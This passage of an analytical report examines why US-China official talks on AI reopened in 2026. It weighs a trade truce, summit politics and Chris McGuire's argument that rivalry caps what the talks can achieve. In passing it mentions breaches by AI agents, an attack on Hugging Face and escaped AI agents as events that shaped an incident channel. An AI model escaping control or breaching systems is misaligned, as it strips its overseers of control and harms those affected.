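| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "Whoever wins SI wins" | Limits on remote access to chips, three days earlier | Threat of countermeasures | Human involvement in military decisions, by Bessent's account |

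The two governments met and agreed on something despite hostile words and new controls. Trump used the last of these slogans at the same news conference where he said the two countries could establish safeguards together, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The day before, he had told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He evidently considers racing China compatible with reaching an agreement with it, at least when no international body is involved.

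The comparison between 2025 and 2026 is the most informative because American officials talked about winning a race in both years, but official AI talks took place only in 2026. Their language barely changed, so it can't explain the difference.

However, the table cannot show that the language was harmless, because it includes no friendly period for comparison. The results are also all small, and none required much trust, because none delays a model, opens a laboratory to inspection or blocks a sale by either country. Restrictions did affect the content of the talks in Geneva, where the Chinese delegation used part of a rare meeting on AI safety to complain about them.

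### Why the talks reopened in 2026

The breaches by AI agents may explain why the dialogue gained a channel for incidents, but not why it began. According to Berkowitz, Bessent concentrated on the incident channel in his meetings before the Washington summit. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold a dialogue, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

Asia Times (2026) reported that some Chinese commentators claimed Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after 28 partners joined China in founding WAICO at the Shanghai conference in July. The dates count against this explanation too, since the two governments agreed to talk before the WAICO signing.

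The trade truce fits the timing better. After their tariff fight in 2025, the two governments had a regular channel between Bessent and He, and they could easily add AI to it. They have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The truce also explains why trade officials took over from the diplomats and security officials of 2024. It explains less well why the leaders chose AI as a subject. The link to the truce also makes the dialogue vulnerable, because if the truce collapsed, the same officials would be fighting over tariffs and minerals while trying to discuss escaped AI agents.

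Both leaders also had their own reasons to want successful summits. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at Natixis, told The Straits Times, in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, that Trump was Xi's "best option" because China needed to stop a spiral of export controls by other parts of the US administration. Trump's party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and he wanted China to buy more from American farmers. A promise to cooperate on AI gave both men something to announce without changing tariffs or chip rules. These motives explain the friendly tone in Shenzhen, but they depend heavily on the two leaders, and Trump has about two years left in office.

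The truce is therefore the most likely reason the talks reopened, and the breaches probably shaped what officials discussed. Chinese press coverage of the reopening has been more sceptical about American motives. The trade economist Cui Fan told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage. Bessent said much the same to CNBC, arguing that American laboratories needed to stay ahead but that keeping humans involved in military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

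### McGuire's limit

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks competition limits what the talks can achieve. According to VOA, he said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks neither country has much interest in limits on AI, because the United States doesn't want to give up its lead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so it doesn't want to accept being second. McGuire still sees some value in dialogue, because it could help each government understand the risks and build a little confidence.

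The record since September mostly supports him. The Shenzhen meeting added at most one principle about military decisions, which Beijing has not confirmed in those terms, and new chip restrictions came the same week. If he is right, softer language would change little, because the obstacle is how closely matched the two countries are in AI.

A critic of the race narrative could reply that speeches and official plans influence how much both governments value winning. Even in a close race, a country can cooperate in some ways without falling behind, such as by reporting an escaped AI agent. Exchanging results from dangerous-capability tests would be a much better test of McGuire's limit than another meeting, because each government would have to show its rival information it would rather hide.
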